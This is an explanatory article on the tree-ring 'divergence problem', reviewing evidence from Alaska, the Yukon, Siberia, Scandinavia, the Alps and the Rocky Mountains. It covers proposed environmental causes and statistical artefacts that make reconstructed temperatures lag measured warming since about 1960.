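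Many of the network's cores are old, which seriously limits its use for studying recent decades. Osborn, Briffa and colleagues (2012), in *Annually resolved patterns of summer temperature over the Northern Hemisphere*, describe a later version with 387 density chronologies, sorted into squares of 5° latitude by 5° longitude. Of the 106 squares with long enough records, 16 lacked complete data up to 1980, 47 up to 1988, and 101 up to 1994. The hemispheric density evidence therefore comes mostly from the 1960s to the 1980s and can't show how the same forests responded to the much warmer summers that followed.

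### Losing the trend and losing the years

Temperature estimates from tree rings can drift too cool and still put neighbouring summers in the right order, as in the second reconstruction in the table of five summers. Rings can also be as wide as expected on average but wide in the wrong years, which weakens the year-to-year agreement with temperature without causing any drift.

The density network clearly shows a difference in trend. Osborn and colleagues describe the decline in density as strong only over large areas and long periods, and mainly at high latitudes. To measure the faster variations, they removed those slower than about 40 years and compared density with local temperature for 1911–1990, which includes three decades of divergence. The correlation was positive in all 109 squares they could test and above 0.6 in 40 of them. They had already discarded 46 chronologies with a weak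 link to local summer temperature, which somewhat flatters this result. Even so, they found that the decline had virtually no effect on the year-to-year relation. Briffa and colleagues could still see the cool summer of 1992, after the eruption of Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines, in the averaged density series, although few sites supplied data by then.

Osborn and colleagues could therefore use the fast variations to estimate how density responds to temperature without the decline distorting the slope. However, this method cannot determine the average level. Their reconstruction became noticeably warmer or cooler depending on which years they used to set the mean, because the later years contained the gap.

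Ring widths at the Firth River, on the Arctic treeline in north-eastern Alaska, changed in the opposite way. In *Varying boreal forest response to Arctic environmental change at the Firth River* (2011), Andreu-Hayles, D'Arrigo and colleagues built ring-width and density records of more than 900 years from spruces there, including many dead trunks. To compare only year-to-year changes with thermometer records, they removed the trends from the temperature data and the influence of previous years from the tree-ring data. Ring width followed summer temperature in 1901–1950 but had no significant relation to it in 1951–2001. The trees had not slowed down, however, and wide rings were more common after 1950 than in earlier centuries.

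Density at the Firth River stayed correlated with July and August temperature through both halves of the century, and only its correlation with June temperature fell significantly. This fits the hemispheric results, in which density also kept its year-to-year agreement with temperature. However, the team removed the trends before testing, so the test could not have detected the kind of slow decline that Briffa and colleagues found.

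The nearest long temperature record for the Firth River comes from Dawson, in Canada's Yukon Territory, about 540 km away. Different weather at the two sites would lower the correlation, but it should have done so in both halves of the century and for both measures. The team also got the same result when they repeated the comparison with regional temperature data.

### Where trees diverged and where they did not

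Divergence was stronger in the north. Citing the 1998 *Nature* paper by Briffa's team, D'Arrigo and colleagues report that the variation shared by tree-ring density and temperature declined by over 30% in some northern regions but by only 5–12% in more southern ones. Edward Cook and colleagues found a similar contrast in 2004 in 14 long ring-width records. The eight from between 55° and 70°N turned downwards in recent decades, while the six from between 30° and 55°N followed the warming more closely.

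Fourteen records is a small number, and the contrast may be exaggerated. D'Arrigo and colleagues point out that the southern group includes a Mongolian record with an especially steep recent rise. The group may also include trees that grew faster because of extra carbon dioxide in the air, although the evidence for that effect is uncertain.

Latitude doesn't reliably predict divergence either. D'Arrigo and colleagues list records without divergence from northern Scandinavia and the northern Yukon, and from places much further south, such as Idaho and Nepal. Results can also differ within one region, or between two measures from the same site. The examples in the table come from their review, except for the Firth River results.

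| Place | Ring width and temperature | Density and temperature |
|---|---|---|
| Seward Peninsula, Alaska | Weaker link after about 1970 | Weaker link from about 1950, more so after 1970 |
| Wrangell Mountains, Alaska | Weaker link after about 1970 | No clear loss |
| Firth River, Alaska | No significant link in 1951–2001 | July–August link steady |
| Taymir Peninsula, Siberia | Weaker link after about 1970 in one record, no divergence in another | |
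| Central Japan | No significant link after about 1962 | |
| Tibet | | Weaker link in recent decades |
| Sol Dav, Mongolia | Strong growth in response to recent warming | |

The table also shows that neither ring width nor density is consistently less prone to divergence. In the hemispheric network, divergence was clearest in density. In the Wrangell Mountains, density kept its signal well enough for researchers to reconstruct summer temperatures back to 1593, which they couldn't do with ring widths from the same sites. Part of this disagreement may come from the tests. Local studies often check year-to-year agreement with temperature, which is usually good for density, while the network's density records diverged in the slow trend. The Seward Peninsula is an exception, since density there lost some of its correlation with May to August temperature. Density records are also far scarcer than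 width records, which makes it hard to compare the two measures across many regions.

Results from western Canada and the Alps are also mixed. In the southern Canadian Rockies and neighbouring ranges, ring width and density near the upper treeline both became less sensitive to average summer temperature, but a reconstruction of daily maximum temperature showed no such loss. In the Alps, the response of the Swiss spruces was too unstable for a reconstruction, but a 500-year spruce record from the Bavarian Forest and the Austrian Alps kept its sensitivity.

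Trees at a single site sometimes respond differently to warming. In one study of eight sites around the far north, Martin Wilmking and colleagues found trees at every site that grew more in response to recent warming and others that grew less or barely responded. Researchers in Lake Clark National Park, in southern Alaska, found a similar split at two of their four treeline sites, where some trees grew faster as summers warmed after 1950 and others did not. An average over all the trees at such a site would show a weak response to temperature, even though growth in some of them still tracked it well.

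The size of a gap can also depend on the thermometer record. At a treeline site in the Yukon, D'Arrigo and colleagues fitted a line to the years before 1965, and it predicted wider rings than the trees formed from 1965 to 1999. They used a version of the Dawson temperature record that specialists had corrected for changes in how the station's readings were taken. A second corrected version, based on the same original readings, has a weaker warming trend, and with it the divergence is considerably smaller but still present.

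### The gap in degrees per decade

Researchers can express the divergence across the hemisphere as the difference between the warming rates in reconstructed and measured temperatures. D'Arrigo and colleagues scaled three reconstructions, based mainly on ring widths, to match the mean and spread of temperatures over land north of 20°N, then compared the trends after 1970. They did the same for a new reconstruction by Rob Wilson and colleagues, built only from 15 regional records that showed no divergence from local temperatures.

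| Tree-ring estimate | Years | Thermometers (°C per decade) | Tree rings (°C per decade) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstructions with one ageing curve for many trees | 1970–1992 | 0.28 | about 0.20 |
| One of these, with traditional detrending | 1970–1992 | 0.28 | almost none |
| Wilson's 15 records without local divergence | 1970–2000 | 0.32 | 0.18 |

The shortfall adds up to about 0.18 °C over 22 years in the first row and about 0.42 °C over 30 years in the last. The gap in the three older reconstructions opened in the mid-1980s, much later than in the density network. The start of divergence varies from around 1950 to the 1980s, depending on the record, so "about 1960" is only a convenient date.

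Judging by the second row, the way researchers remove the effect of ageing can erase most of a recent trend. Each of Wilson's 15 records had kept up with its local thermometers, but the reconstruction combining them lagged behind hemispheric warming by more than the older reconstructions had. One likely reason is that the trees respond mostly to summer temperatures, while the comparison used annual ones. When Wilson and colleagues compared the same reconstruction with daily maximum temperatures from May to August, they found no recent divergence.

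The scaling method may also account for some of the shortfall. It can shrink a lasting warming trend to r times its true size, so a correlation of 0.7 could reduce a true trend of 0.28 °C per decade to 0.20 °C, the figure in the first row, without any change in how the trees respond. But hemispheric reconstructions usually follow slow changes better than fast ones, so scaling probably explains only part of the shortfall.

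### Newer records from Alaska and the Alps

White spruces in interior Alaska have grown markedly less since the 1970s than they did in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, according to the Arctic Research Consortium of the United States (ARCUS).

The Alps have also warmed, by more than 2 °C between 1864 and 2017, but some trees there have kept a strong temperature signal. Kuhl, Esper and colleagues (2024), in *Revising Alpine summer temperatures since 881 CE*, measured latewood density in living larches and in timber from old buildings in two valleys of south-western Switzerland. Their record covers 881 to 2017. For 1901–2017, its correlation with May to September temperature reached 0.7 or more over much of France, Switzerland, southern Germany, northern Italy and western Austria.

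Every few years, caterpillars of the larch budmoth strip the needles from these larches, and density drops sharply whatever the weather. Kuhl and colleagues could correct for this because the drops are abrupt. For the years since 1616, they also compared the larches with trees that the moth had not attacked, so as not to mistake a cold summer for an outbreak. Divergence is harder to correct because it builds up slowly and can look like a real change in climate.

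Kuhl and colleagues tested their calibration on two halves of the record, 1901–1959 and 1960–2017, and then fitted the final version to all 117 years, including the warm decades that researchers working with the northern density network had left out. However, a correlation over the full period includes the warming trend that trees and thermometers share, and the last ten years make up less than a tenth of that period. If the larches had begun to lag behind the temperature in those years, the correlation would have fallen only slightly.

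## What in the trees' surroundings could have weakened the temperature signal?

Researchers have proposed five main changes that could explain divergence: drier soils, summers too warm for the trees, later snowmelt, weaker sunlight and a thinner ozone layer. No experiment can repeat the twentieth century without one of these changes, so most of the evidence comes from checking which forests lost their temperature signal, and when.

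### Drought brought on by warming

Warm air makes a tree lose water faster through the pores in its needles. If the roots can't keep up, the pores close. This saves water but also keeps out carbon dioxide, so the tree makes less sugar. New wood cells also need water pressure to swell to full size. A spruce that used to grow best in warm summers may therefore start to grow best in wet ones, even if rainfall stays the same. If drought caused the divergence, growth should have fallen most on warm, dry ground, and the correlation between growth and rainfall should have risen as the correlation between growth and temperature fell.

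Barber and colleagues tested for drought stress in 2000 in white spruces from 20 productive upland stands in interior Alaska. According to the 2007 review by D'Arrigo and colleagues, they compared ring width, density and carbon isotopes with an index that combined temperature and rainfall. Trees that close their pores to save water build wood with a larger share of the heavy form of carbon. The index showed warm, dry conditions in the late twentieth century that were unprecedented in the record, and the fastest-growing trees had lost the most temperature sensitivity. However, these stands are well inside the forest, not at the treeline.

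Lloyd and Fastie (2002) studied eight treeline sites in Alaska and found that warmer temperatures after about 1950 were associated with reduced growth in every region except the wettest, the Alaska Range. Growth declines were more common at the warmer and drier sites, as the drought explanation predicts.

Interior Alaska may now be too warm and dry for white spruce in an average year. According to a US Geological Survey atlas cited by ARCUS, the species does not grow naturally where July averages more than 15.7 °C unless precipitation is well above 270 mm. The region's July average rose from 15.7 °C in 1906–1951 to 16.7 °C in 1952–2006, while precipitation fell from 297 mm to 272 mm.

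Poor growth in warm summers does not by itself show that trees' response to warmth has changed. Cores from randomly located plots across interior Alaska show that warm growing seasons have coincided with narrow rings throughout the century of weather records at Fairbanks, with little sign of a change. Drought probably does limit those spruces, but their rings were never a good record of temperature, so they cannot explain why trees elsewhere stopped recording it well.

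White spruces along the Coppermine and Thelon rivers in northern Canada offer a better test, because they grow at the treeline and had shown no obvious drought stress. *Tree growth and inferred temperature variability at the North American Arctic treeline* (D'Arrigo, Jacoby and colleagues, 2009) compared their ring widths with records from the nearest weather stations. On the Thelon, the correlation between ring width and July–August temperature fell from 0.56 in 1950–1979 to 0.06 in 1980–2002. Growth also declined, and ring width became positively correlated with precipitation. On the Coppermine, the correlation with June–July temperature fell from 0.36 in 1933–1979 to 0.06 in 1980–2003, but growth did not decline, and the correlation with precipitation stayed weak and mostly negative.

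Drought therefore fits the Thelon trees but not the Coppermine trees. The Coppermine result is also weak evidence of any change, because with so few years, a difference of that size would turn up by chance nearly a quarter of the time, compared with about one time in 20 for the Thelon.

Drought works best as an explanation for ring widths in Alaska and parts of north-western Canada. It is a poor explanation for the decline across the hemispheric density network, whose sites are mostly cool and moist.

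### Neighbouring trees with opposite responses

Drought might also affect only some of the trees at a site, depending on the soil, slope and frozen ground beneath each one. *Recent climate warming forces contrasting growth responses of white spruce at treeline* (Wilmking, Juday and colleagues, 2004) reports on 1,558 white spruces at 13 sites in two Alaskan mountain ranges. Warm Julys reduced growth in 40% of the trees, warm springs increased it in 36%, and the other 24% had no significant link with climate. Both kinds of response occurred at every site.

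How far averaging such trees weakens the signal depends on the mix. If a share p of the trees grows by an amount b for each degree of warming and the rest shrink by the same amount, the average changes by

p·b − (1 − p)·b = (2p − 1)·b.

If 60% of the trees grow more in warmer conditions and 40% grow less by the same amount, the average change is only a fifth of each tree's response, and with an even split it is zero.

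Wilmking, D'Arrigo and colleagues (2005), in *Increased temperature sensitivity and divergent growth trends in circumpolar boreal forests*, looked for the same split at the eight northern sites mentioned earlier, which include Labrador, northern Sweden, the Polar Urals and Mongolia. They sorted the trees at each site by whether growth had a significant positive or negative correlation with local monthly temperatures. Their counts add up to 337 trees that responded positively, 343 that responded negatively and 258 that did neither, but almost two-thirds of the trees came from the Alaska Range.

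In the Mackenzie Mountains of north-western Canada, growth in two groups of trees had no significant link with May–August temperature in 1921–1960. After 1960, the correlations were 0.80 for one group and −0.77 for the other, using values smoothed over five years. Wilmking and colleagues concluded that most individual trees had become more sensitive to temperature, and that the loss of sensitivity in earlier studies came partly from averaging trees together.

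This conclusion is partly circular. The team sorted the trees by how they had responded in recent decades, then found strong responses in those decades. Even trees that differed only by chance would look more sensitive after such sorting. The Labrador result is harder to dismiss, since the team sorted the trees there in the same way but found no split in their growth trends. Labrador was also the only one of the eight sites in a region that had cooled, which supports the idea that warming caused the split elsewhere, though a single site isn't enough to establish this.

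It is also unclear why trees respond differently. The proportion of trees giving each response varied between Alaskan sites with the moisture available, which suggests that drought plays a role. But within a site, a tree's position in the landscape did not clearly predict its response.

### Summers too warm for the trees

Warmth can reduce growth even without a drought. Photosynthesis speeds up as the air warms, but the gain shrinks at higher temperatures. Respiration, which uses up sugar, keeps increasing, so above some optimum a warmer summer leaves the tree with less sugar for new wood.

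D'Arrigo, Kaufmann and colleagues (2004), in *Thresholds for warming-induced growth decline at elevational tree line*, looked for such an optimum in white spruces at Twisted Tree–Heartrot Hill, the Yukon treeline site where trees grew less after 1965 than a line fitted to earlier years predicted. They replaced the straight line with the simplest curve that can rise and then fall:

ring index = a + b₁·T + b₂·T²,

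where T is the average temperature of July and August. If b₁ is positive and b₂ is negative, growth peaks at T = −b₁ / (2b₂). Their estimates were 82.18 and −0.363, with temperature in tenths of a degree, so the peak is at 82.18 / 0.726 = 113 tenths, or 11.3 °C. Their 2007 review gives separate optima of 12.4 °C for July and 10.0 °C for August, which have nearly the same average. Summers at Dawson, the nearest long-running weather station, have consistently been warmer than this since the 1960s.

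Two series that both drift over time can seem related by accident, so the team tested whether each model's errors also drifted. Only the straight line's errors did, so the curve describes the long-term relation better.

The location of the peak is much less certain, with a 95% confidence interval of 7.0 to 17.6 °C. The decline after 1965 also rests on fewer and fewer trees, with 67 cores covering 1965 but only 10 covering 1998. The team chose 1965 as the dividing year partly by inspecting the data, which tends to exaggerate the contrast between the two periods.

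The thermometer record is another source of doubt because it comes from Dawson, which is about 125 km from the trees, roughly 900 m lower, and on the other side of a mountain range. Summers at the site could be about 3.5 °C cooler than at Dawson, which would put the trees' optimum near 7.8 °C. A constant difference would not affect the shape of the curve, but an error in the warming trend would. The two corrected versions of the Dawson record have different warming trends, and D'Arrigo and colleagues accept in the review that the optima would have to change if the version with less warming is more accurate.

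Other researchers have estimated similar ceilings. Lloyd (2013) cites a July mean of 12 °C for white spruce in northern Alaska, and a May–July mean of 11 to 12 °C across the region from the Bering Sea coast to the interior. These figures cover different months and come from different weather records, so their similarity does not show that the species has a single ceiling. D'Arrigo and colleagues say that their estimate applies only to their site and depends partly on how much water is available there, which makes it hard to separate the effect of a temperature ceiling from that of drought.

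Few summers before 1965 were warmer than the estimated optimum, but most later ones were. Any other influence that began to slow growth in the 1960s would therefore bend the curve as heat above the optimum would, and its effect would appear in the fit as an effect of temperature.

### Later snowmelt

Snow could weaken the signal at the start of the growing season. In *Influence of snowfall and melt timing on tree growth in subarctic Eurasia*, Vaganov, Hughes and Kirdyanov (1999) combined ring widths and densities from the Siberian Arctic with a model of tree growth. They linked the loss of temperature sensitivity to an increase in winter precipitation since the 1960s. Deeper snow takes longer to melt, so the soil warms and growth starts later. Warm days in early summer then add little growth, because the roots are still cold. At some northern sites the stem grows for only about four weeks,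 so a one-week delay could remove a quarter of the season.

The proposed delay is plausible, but the direct evidence is mixed. *Multi-scale Influence of Snowmelt on Xylogenesis of Black Spruce* describes a test on trees that had snow on the ground for 173 to 199 days a year and formed wood for 99 to 117 days. Over the long term, snowmelt was significantly related to when wood formation began, how long it lasted and how many cells the trees produced. Over the short term, the date of complete snowmelt was related only to when wood formation began. A year-by-year effect on ring width would weaken the correlation with summer temperature, but a late start did not reliably mean a narrow ring that year.

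Sanmiguel-Vallelado (2020) notes that some other studies found soil temperature had little influence on stem growth and concluded that air temperature was the main limit. The cambium of many conifers becomes active only when the air reaches about 5 °C. If air temperature is the main limit on growth, snow on the ground matters less.

The snowfall explanation applies only where winters became snowier, so it could account for the divergence in parts of Siberia but not in every forest where it occurred. At Dawson, annual precipitation had no long-term trend, although precipitation could have shifted from summer rain to winter snow without changing the annual total.

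### Less sunlight

From about the 1950s to the 1980s, less sunlight reached the ground in many parts of the world. Scientists call this global dimming and attribute it to changes in clouds and to air pollution, whose fine particles (aerosols) scatter and absorb light. The 2007 review by D'Arrigo and colleagues cites an average loss of 4–6% over 1961–1990, and a loss of 3.7% per decade at many Arctic sites. The loss varies by region, and satellite estimates sometimes differ from ground measurements.

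Northern forests may be especially sensitive to dimming, because they are often cloudy and have short growing seasons. A widely used model of ring growth, the Vaganov–Shashkin model, expresses the effect simply. Where cold limits growth,

growth rate ∝ (temperature factor) × (sunlight).

Suppose that warming raises the temperature factor by 8% while sunlight falls by 10%. The growth rate is then 1.08 × 0.90 ≈ 0.97 of its old value, so the trees grow slightly less in a warmer decade. Someone inferring temperature from the rings alone would conclude that it had cooled.

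If dimming caused divergence, the gap should be largest where trees were already short of light. Stine and Huybers (2014), in *Arctic tree rings as recorders of variations in light availability*, tested this with latewood density from sites north of 50°N in Schweingruber's collection. They divided the sites into cloudy and clear, and into cold and warm, at the middle value of each scale. They removed the part of each density series that followed local temperature and measured the trend in the remainder over 1955–1975, when Arctic sunlight fell by roughly 10%.

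Over those years, temperature at the sites rose by 0.13 °C per decade while density fell by 0.21 standard deviations per decade. The unexplained decline was strongest in the cloudy areas, weaker in the clear, warm areas and absent in the clear, cold ones. After averaging the sites in 15° squares to reduce noise, Stine and Huybers found a correlation of 0.65 between the size of the decline and how short of light the area was. Among individual sites, the correlation was 0.32. Ring width gave a weaker result in the same direction. The relation was also in the same direction for each of the seven tree species they could test separately, though for three it was not statistically significant.

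Volcanic eruptions provide an independent check on the effect of light. Large eruptions put aerosols into the upper atmosphere that dim the sun for a year or more. After the 15 largest eruptions between 1300 and 1950, tree-ring density dropped more in cloudy areas than in clear ones. Eruptions also cool the air, but density fell more at cloudy, warm sites than at clear, cold ones, which is hard to explain by cooling alone. The areas with the largest volcanic drops also tended to have the largest declines in 1955–1975 (correlation 0.66). Stine (2015) describes this and work by Tingley (2014) as two lines of evidence that use volcanic dimming to separate the effects of light and cold.

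The volcanic result makes dimming the best-tested explanation that could apply across the whole north, but the evidence still has gaps. Stine and Huybers inferred the shortage of light from the usual cloudiness of each area, not from measurements at the trees. A correlation of 0.65 leaves more than half of the variation between areas unexplained. Light scattered by clouds and aerosols also reaches further into the tree canopy than direct sunlight, which could offset part of the loss.

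Their test ends in 1975, after which the number of density records drops sharply. Sunlight began to recover in many places around 1990 as industrial countries cut their pollution. If dimming had been the main cause, the gap between tree-ring and thermometer temperatures in those places should have started to narrow, but too few density records cover the years since then to show whether it did.

### Pollution around Norilsk

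Industrial pollution directly harmed forests in the most polluted parts of the Arctic. In *Ecological and conceptual consequences of Arctic pollution*, Kirdyanov, Krusic and Shishov (2020) used the rings of hundreds of living and dead conifers to date the damage since the 1930s around Norilsk, a Siberian mining and smelting centre. They also measured the chemistry of the wood and soil. Up to 100% of trees died downwind of the city, and the pollution has destroyed 24,000 km² of forest since the 1960s. Concentrations of sulphur, copper and nickel rose steeply over the same period.

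Poisoning on this scale explains the narrow rings near Norilsk but not those in Alaska. Kirdyanov and colleagues propose that Arctic haze reduced the sunlight reaching more distant forests. They used a forward model, which calculates the rings a tree should form from the weather and sunlight it receives, and concluded that dimming can explain divergence around the whole Arctic. The modelling used undamaged larch and spruce stands across Russia's northern forest, and Polar Journal reproduces a map of them.

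The model shows that dimming could have been enough to cause the gap, but not that it did. Direct observations are also scarce. In the University of Cambridge's *Tree rings show scale of Arctic pollution is worse than previously thought*, Ulf Büntgen, who led the research, says that a lack of long-term monitoring had hidden the impact of pollution in Siberia. The main independent support for the wider claim is still the geographical pattern that Stine and Huybers found.

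Local air pollution may also have affected trees further south. Researchers have linked sulphur dioxide to reduced growth in spruces and firs at low elevations in the Bavarian Forest, and have suggested that it caused cypresses in central Japan to lose their temperature signal after about 1962.

### Ozone loss

Ozone in the upper atmosphere absorbs ultraviolet light, so a thinner ozone layer lets more of it reach the ground. In experiments, extra ultraviolet light has reduced photosynthesis in some plants. Briffa and colleagues considered ozone loss a possible cause because it would be widespread, like the decline in wood density across their tree-ring network.

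Ozone has the weakest evidence of the five proposed causes. In 2004, researchers compared satellite measurements of ozone with the part of the tree-ring density record that temperature did not explain. The correlations were marginally significant in some northern regions, and the researchers called the results far from conclusive. The satellite record begins in 1979, some two decades after density began to fall, and most of the density series had ended by the early 1990s. With only about 15 years of overlap, a correlation has to exceed roughly 0.5 to be statistically significant. The comparison also left out ring widths, which diverged too.

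### Why the causes are hard to separate

The five causes predict different patterns, which should make them easy to tell apart.

| Proposed cause | Where the gap should be largest | When it should shrink |
|---|---|---|
| Drought | Warm, dry ground | In wet summers |
| Temperature ceiling | Sites where summers have passed the optimum | In cool summers |
| Later snowmelt | Regions where winters became snowier | After winters with little snow |
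| Less sunlight | Cloudy northern forests | As skies clear |
| Ozone loss | High latitudes | As the ozone layer recovers |

In practice, several of these changes happened in the same decades and the same places. This makes it hard to estimate their effects separately. Suppose researchers fit ring density to both temperature and sunlight, and the two have a correlation of ρ with each other. The overlap multiplies the variance of each estimated effect by

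1 / (1 − ρ²).

When temperature and another environmental factor have correlation ρ, a regression on both multiplies the variance of each estimated effect by 1/(1 − ρ²), compared with uncorrelated factors. When ρ is 0.9 this multiplier is about 5.3, so the margin of error more than doubles. When ρ is 0.98 it is about 25, and the margin of error is five times as large. A density record smoothed to show slow changes has only about one independent value per decade, so there is little data to offset the wider margin.

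Comparing changes from one year to the next makes it easier to separate the effects of summer warmth, snow and cloud, which vary more independently from year to year than over decades. On the Thelon, this comparison showed the same loss of signal as the original data, with the correlation between ring width and temperature falling from 0.61 to 0.05, so a shared trend cannot be the whole explanation there. The method cannot explain the hemispheric density decline, because it removes slow trends, and there only the slow trends diverged while the year-to-year agreement stayed good.

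Dimming may also have weakened the signal indirectly. D'Arrigo and colleagues note that it may have slowed the warming of days relative to nights. Trees at the treeline may respond more to daytime warmth, so they would lag behind a record of average temperature even if the weaker light did not affect them directly. Part of the gap would then come from comparing the trees with average rather than daytime temperature.

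Researchers also disagree about whether the divergence is a single phenomenon with a single cause. Briffa's team argued that a decline over such a wide area needs a cause that acts over a wide area. The 2007 review found no consistent pattern that favoured one cause, and concluded that the reasons probably vary with place and species. It treated the problem as real but doubted that it was a single phenomenon. This view fits the local evidence better, since neither drought nor snowmelt could explain every site. But dimming could still have added a weaker effect across the cloudy parts of the north, and any explanation also has to account for the northern sites that did not diverge.

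In *Exploring potential drivers of divergence in tree-ring based temperature reconstructions*, Kunz, Wilson and colleagues (2025) collected latewood density and blue intensity records up to 2021 from two areas of the Yukon. They found that divergence there is mainly a difference in trend, not a loss of year-to-year agreement. Drought in particular summers should have disturbed the year-to-year agreement, so this result is evidence against drought as the main cause of the divergence in density there. The divergence was larger in blue intensity than in density, and the trees followed daily maximum temperature best and daily minimum temperature worst. Its size also depended on how the team corrected for the trees' ageing.

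Growth models could help to separate the causes, because researchers can change one influence while holding the others constant. The models need more development first, especially for density, where the hemispheric decline was clearest. MONOSTAR, a European research project, is building one that simulates both ring width and density. *Modelling non-stationary tree growth responses to global warming*, the European Commission's CORDIS summary of the project up to September 2025, describes a conclusive explanation for divergence as "still missing". By 2023 the team had sampled 69 sites in 17 countries, and it has set up five stations that record weather and growth together. The researchers plan to run the model in reverse to work out which combination of influences could have produced the measured rings.

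## How much of the gap came from sampling and statistics?

Drought, heat, snow, dimming and ozone loss all act on the tree. A gap between tree rings and thermometers can also appear when the trees have not changed, because of how researchers choose which trees to core, remove the effect of ageing, and select temperatures for comparison. In nine new density records from the Rocky Mountains, these choices account for nearly all of the long-term gap, but not for the loss of year-to-year agreement at the southern sites.

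### Ways to create a gap by accident

Esper and Frank describe ten ways researchers can find divergence where there is none, and admit that they learned some of them from their own mistakes. One of the more important is detrending, which removes the effect of a tree's age from its ring measurements. The Hugershoff curve, usually used for density, can rise as well as fall, so it can also remove the effect of warming late in a tree's life.

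An invented tree shows the effect. Its density has no ageing trend. It stays at 1.00 for 80 years, then climbs steadily to 1.20 over the next 40 as summers warm. The table compares dividing the density by the best-fitting straight line, which slopes upwards, with dividing it by a level line.

| Year of the tree's life | Density | Divided by the sloping line | Divided by a level line |
|---|---|---|---|
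| 0 | 1.00 | 1.05 | 0.97 |
| 80 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| 120 | 1.20 | 1.08 | 1.16 |

The level line keeps the full 20% rise. The sloping line leaves a 3% rise over the tree's life and adds a false cooling in the first 80 years. In 2008, Melvin and Briffa named this problem "trend distortion" in *A "signal-free" approach to dendroclimatic standardisation*. They noted that it is worst at the ends of a chronology, where researchers look for divergence.

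Their remedy separates the climate signal from the ageing curve through repeated detrending. Researchers detrend the trees, average them into a chronology, and divide each tree's original measurements by that chronology. This removes most of the variation the trees share, so a new ageing curve fitted to the remainder should contain less of the climate signal. They then detrend the original measurements with the new curves and repeat the cycle until the chronology stops changing.

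The repetition only helps if the trees differ in age. If every tree in a forest were like the invented one, the first chronology would end at 1.08. Dividing 1.20 by 1.08 gives 1.11, which is where the sloping line ended, so the second curve would be the same as the first. For this reason, many researchers combine the signal-free method with a rule that the curve may not rise.

The choice of site can also create a gap. Rings from well below the treeline may differ from the thermometer record in every decade, and someone who looks only at recent decades may mistake this for divergence. Most collections of cores end between the early 1970s and the 2000s, so a record that combines them often loses trees towards the present. This change in the mix of trees can produce a jump or wider swings unrelated to the weather.

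Comparing the trees with the wrong months is a harder mistake to notice. In most of the northern forest, spring and autumn have warmed more than summer. Suppose April and May warm by 2.5 °C and June to September by 1.0 °C. The April to September average then rises by 1.5 °C. A tree that responds perfectly to June, July and August temperatures records only 1.0 °C of warming, so it appears to have missed 0.5 °C.

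### Northern Sweden

Researchers reported early on a divergence in both ring width and density at Torneträsk in Arctic Sweden. The two measures were also inconsistent with each other over the most recent 200 years, although both depend mainly on summer temperature.

Melvin, Grudd and Briffa (2013), in *Potential bias in 'updating' tree-ring chronologies using regional curve standardisation*, reprocessed 1,500 years of data from the area and found two faults. The first was a systematic bias in some of the density measurements. Joining readings from different sources can create this kind of false step in the record, and the team warned that anyone updating an old density record may need to make a similar adjustment.

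The second fault came from the choice of living trees. Slow-growing trees tend to live longer, so the oldest rings in a sample of living trees come mostly from slow growers. Many of the recent rings come from young trees that grew fast enough to be worth coring. Applying a single regional ageing curve to all the trees can turn this difference into a trend over time, so the team recommended separate curves for slow and fast growers. With both faults corrected, ring width and density gave largely the same history, in which summers around 900–1100 were about as warm as those of the late twentieth century.

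According to Homfeld and colleagues, later records from northern Scandinavia reproduce the recent warming without divergence, though they still differ in the changes they show over centuries. So the early Swedish reports no longer count as evidence that trees stopped recording temperature.

In the Torneträsk pines that Homfeld and colleagues sampled, however, the link between July temperature and the lowest density in each ring, which forms in the earlywood, weakened abruptly from the mid-1980s. This density had tended to be lower in warm Julys, with a correlation of −0.53 over the whole record. Maximum latewood density stayed mostly stable, with only a slight decline after 1980.

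### Which thermometer record?

The temperature data can also contribute to a gap. Kunz and colleagues compared tree rings from two Yukon sites with two widely used gridded temperature records, one from the research organisation Berkeley Earth and the other from the Climatic Research Unit (CRU) in England. Gridded records estimate local temperature by combining data from nearby weather stations. They also tried five detrending methods and three kinds of temperature (daily mean, maximum and minimum), which gives 30 possible combinations for each site.

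The choice of temperature measure made the most difference. In this region, nights warmed steadily from 1901, while daytime highs stayed level until the 1970s and then rose sharply. For parts of the 1940s to 1980s, the two differed by more than 0.8 °C, each measured relative to its own average. Tree-ring density had a correlation of about 0.7 with daytime highs at both sites, compared with 0.5 for nightly lows. Mean temperature includes the night-time warming, which the trees did not follow.

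At Canyon Lake, the drier southern site, the choice of gridded temperature record could change the direction of the gap. Tree-ring density rose more slowly than the Berkeley Earth temperatures, which rise faster in recent decades, but slightly faster than the CRU temperatures. The two records have repeatedly differed by more than 0.5 °C in single years since 1990. The Yukon has so few weather stations that neither record is clearly right.

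A single summer can also distort the comparison. In August 1959 a cold spell ended the season early at the northern site, on the North Klondike River, and the trees formed a ring more than four standard deviations below the average density. The weather station at Dawson, 56 km away, recorded the cold, but stations further south did not. The CRU value for that summer was 0.6 °C higher than Berkeley Earth's, apparently because CRU gave the southern stations more weight. The moving correlation with the CRU record drops for decades on either side of 1959, even though the low ring density reflected a real cold spell.

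At Canyon Lake, the two largest shortfalls in density came in 1958 and 1998, which had the driest March-to-July periods in a 96-year rainfall record. Temperatures estimated from density were 2.7 and 1.8 °C too low in those summers. When 1958 was left out, density's moving correlation stayed level or rose in mid-century instead of declining. Because the windows overlap, that one dry year was enough to cause a long dip.

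The team judged that none of the 30 combinations clearly repaired the record. The signal-free method with a curve that could not rise came closest, but the density record still showed less warming than was measured.

### Nine sites in the Rocky Mountains

In *Exorcizing Divergence in Tree-Ring Density Along the Rocky Mountains* (2026), Kunz, Torbenson and colleagues extended the test from the Yukon to the whole mountain chain. They built nine new density chronologies between 38° and 69°N, from white spruce at five northern sites and Engelmann spruce at four southern ones. At each site they sampled at least 50 living trees, including some less than 50 years old, close to the treeline, which lies at about 570 m in the far north and above 3,500 m in Colorado. Each chronology contains 93 to 113 series. The nearest sites in the original northern network of the 1990s typically had 24 to 30, and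 their records end in 1983, before most of the recent warming.

The team scaled each chronology to the local temperature in 1893–1950, before divergence is usually said to begin. They then subtracted the measured temperature from the tree-ring temperature, smoothed the difference over ten years and fitted a straight line to it for 1951–2020. The residual trend is the slope of that line multiplied by 70 years. A value of −1.00 °C means that the tree-ring temperature fell 1 °C behind the measured temperature over the period.

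They began with Hugershoff curves and April to September temperatures, as the original researchers had, but the first row of the table already uses daily maximum instead of mean temperature. Each later row adds one more change to those in the rows above it.

| Change | North (°C, 1951–2020) | South (°C, 1951–2020) |
|---|---|---|
| Hugershoff curves, April–September | −1.49 | −1.14 |
| Signal-free curves that cannot rise | −0.90 | −0.38 |
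| Each site's best months | −0.33 | −0.12 |
| Sites pooled into one regional record | −0.09 | slightly positive |

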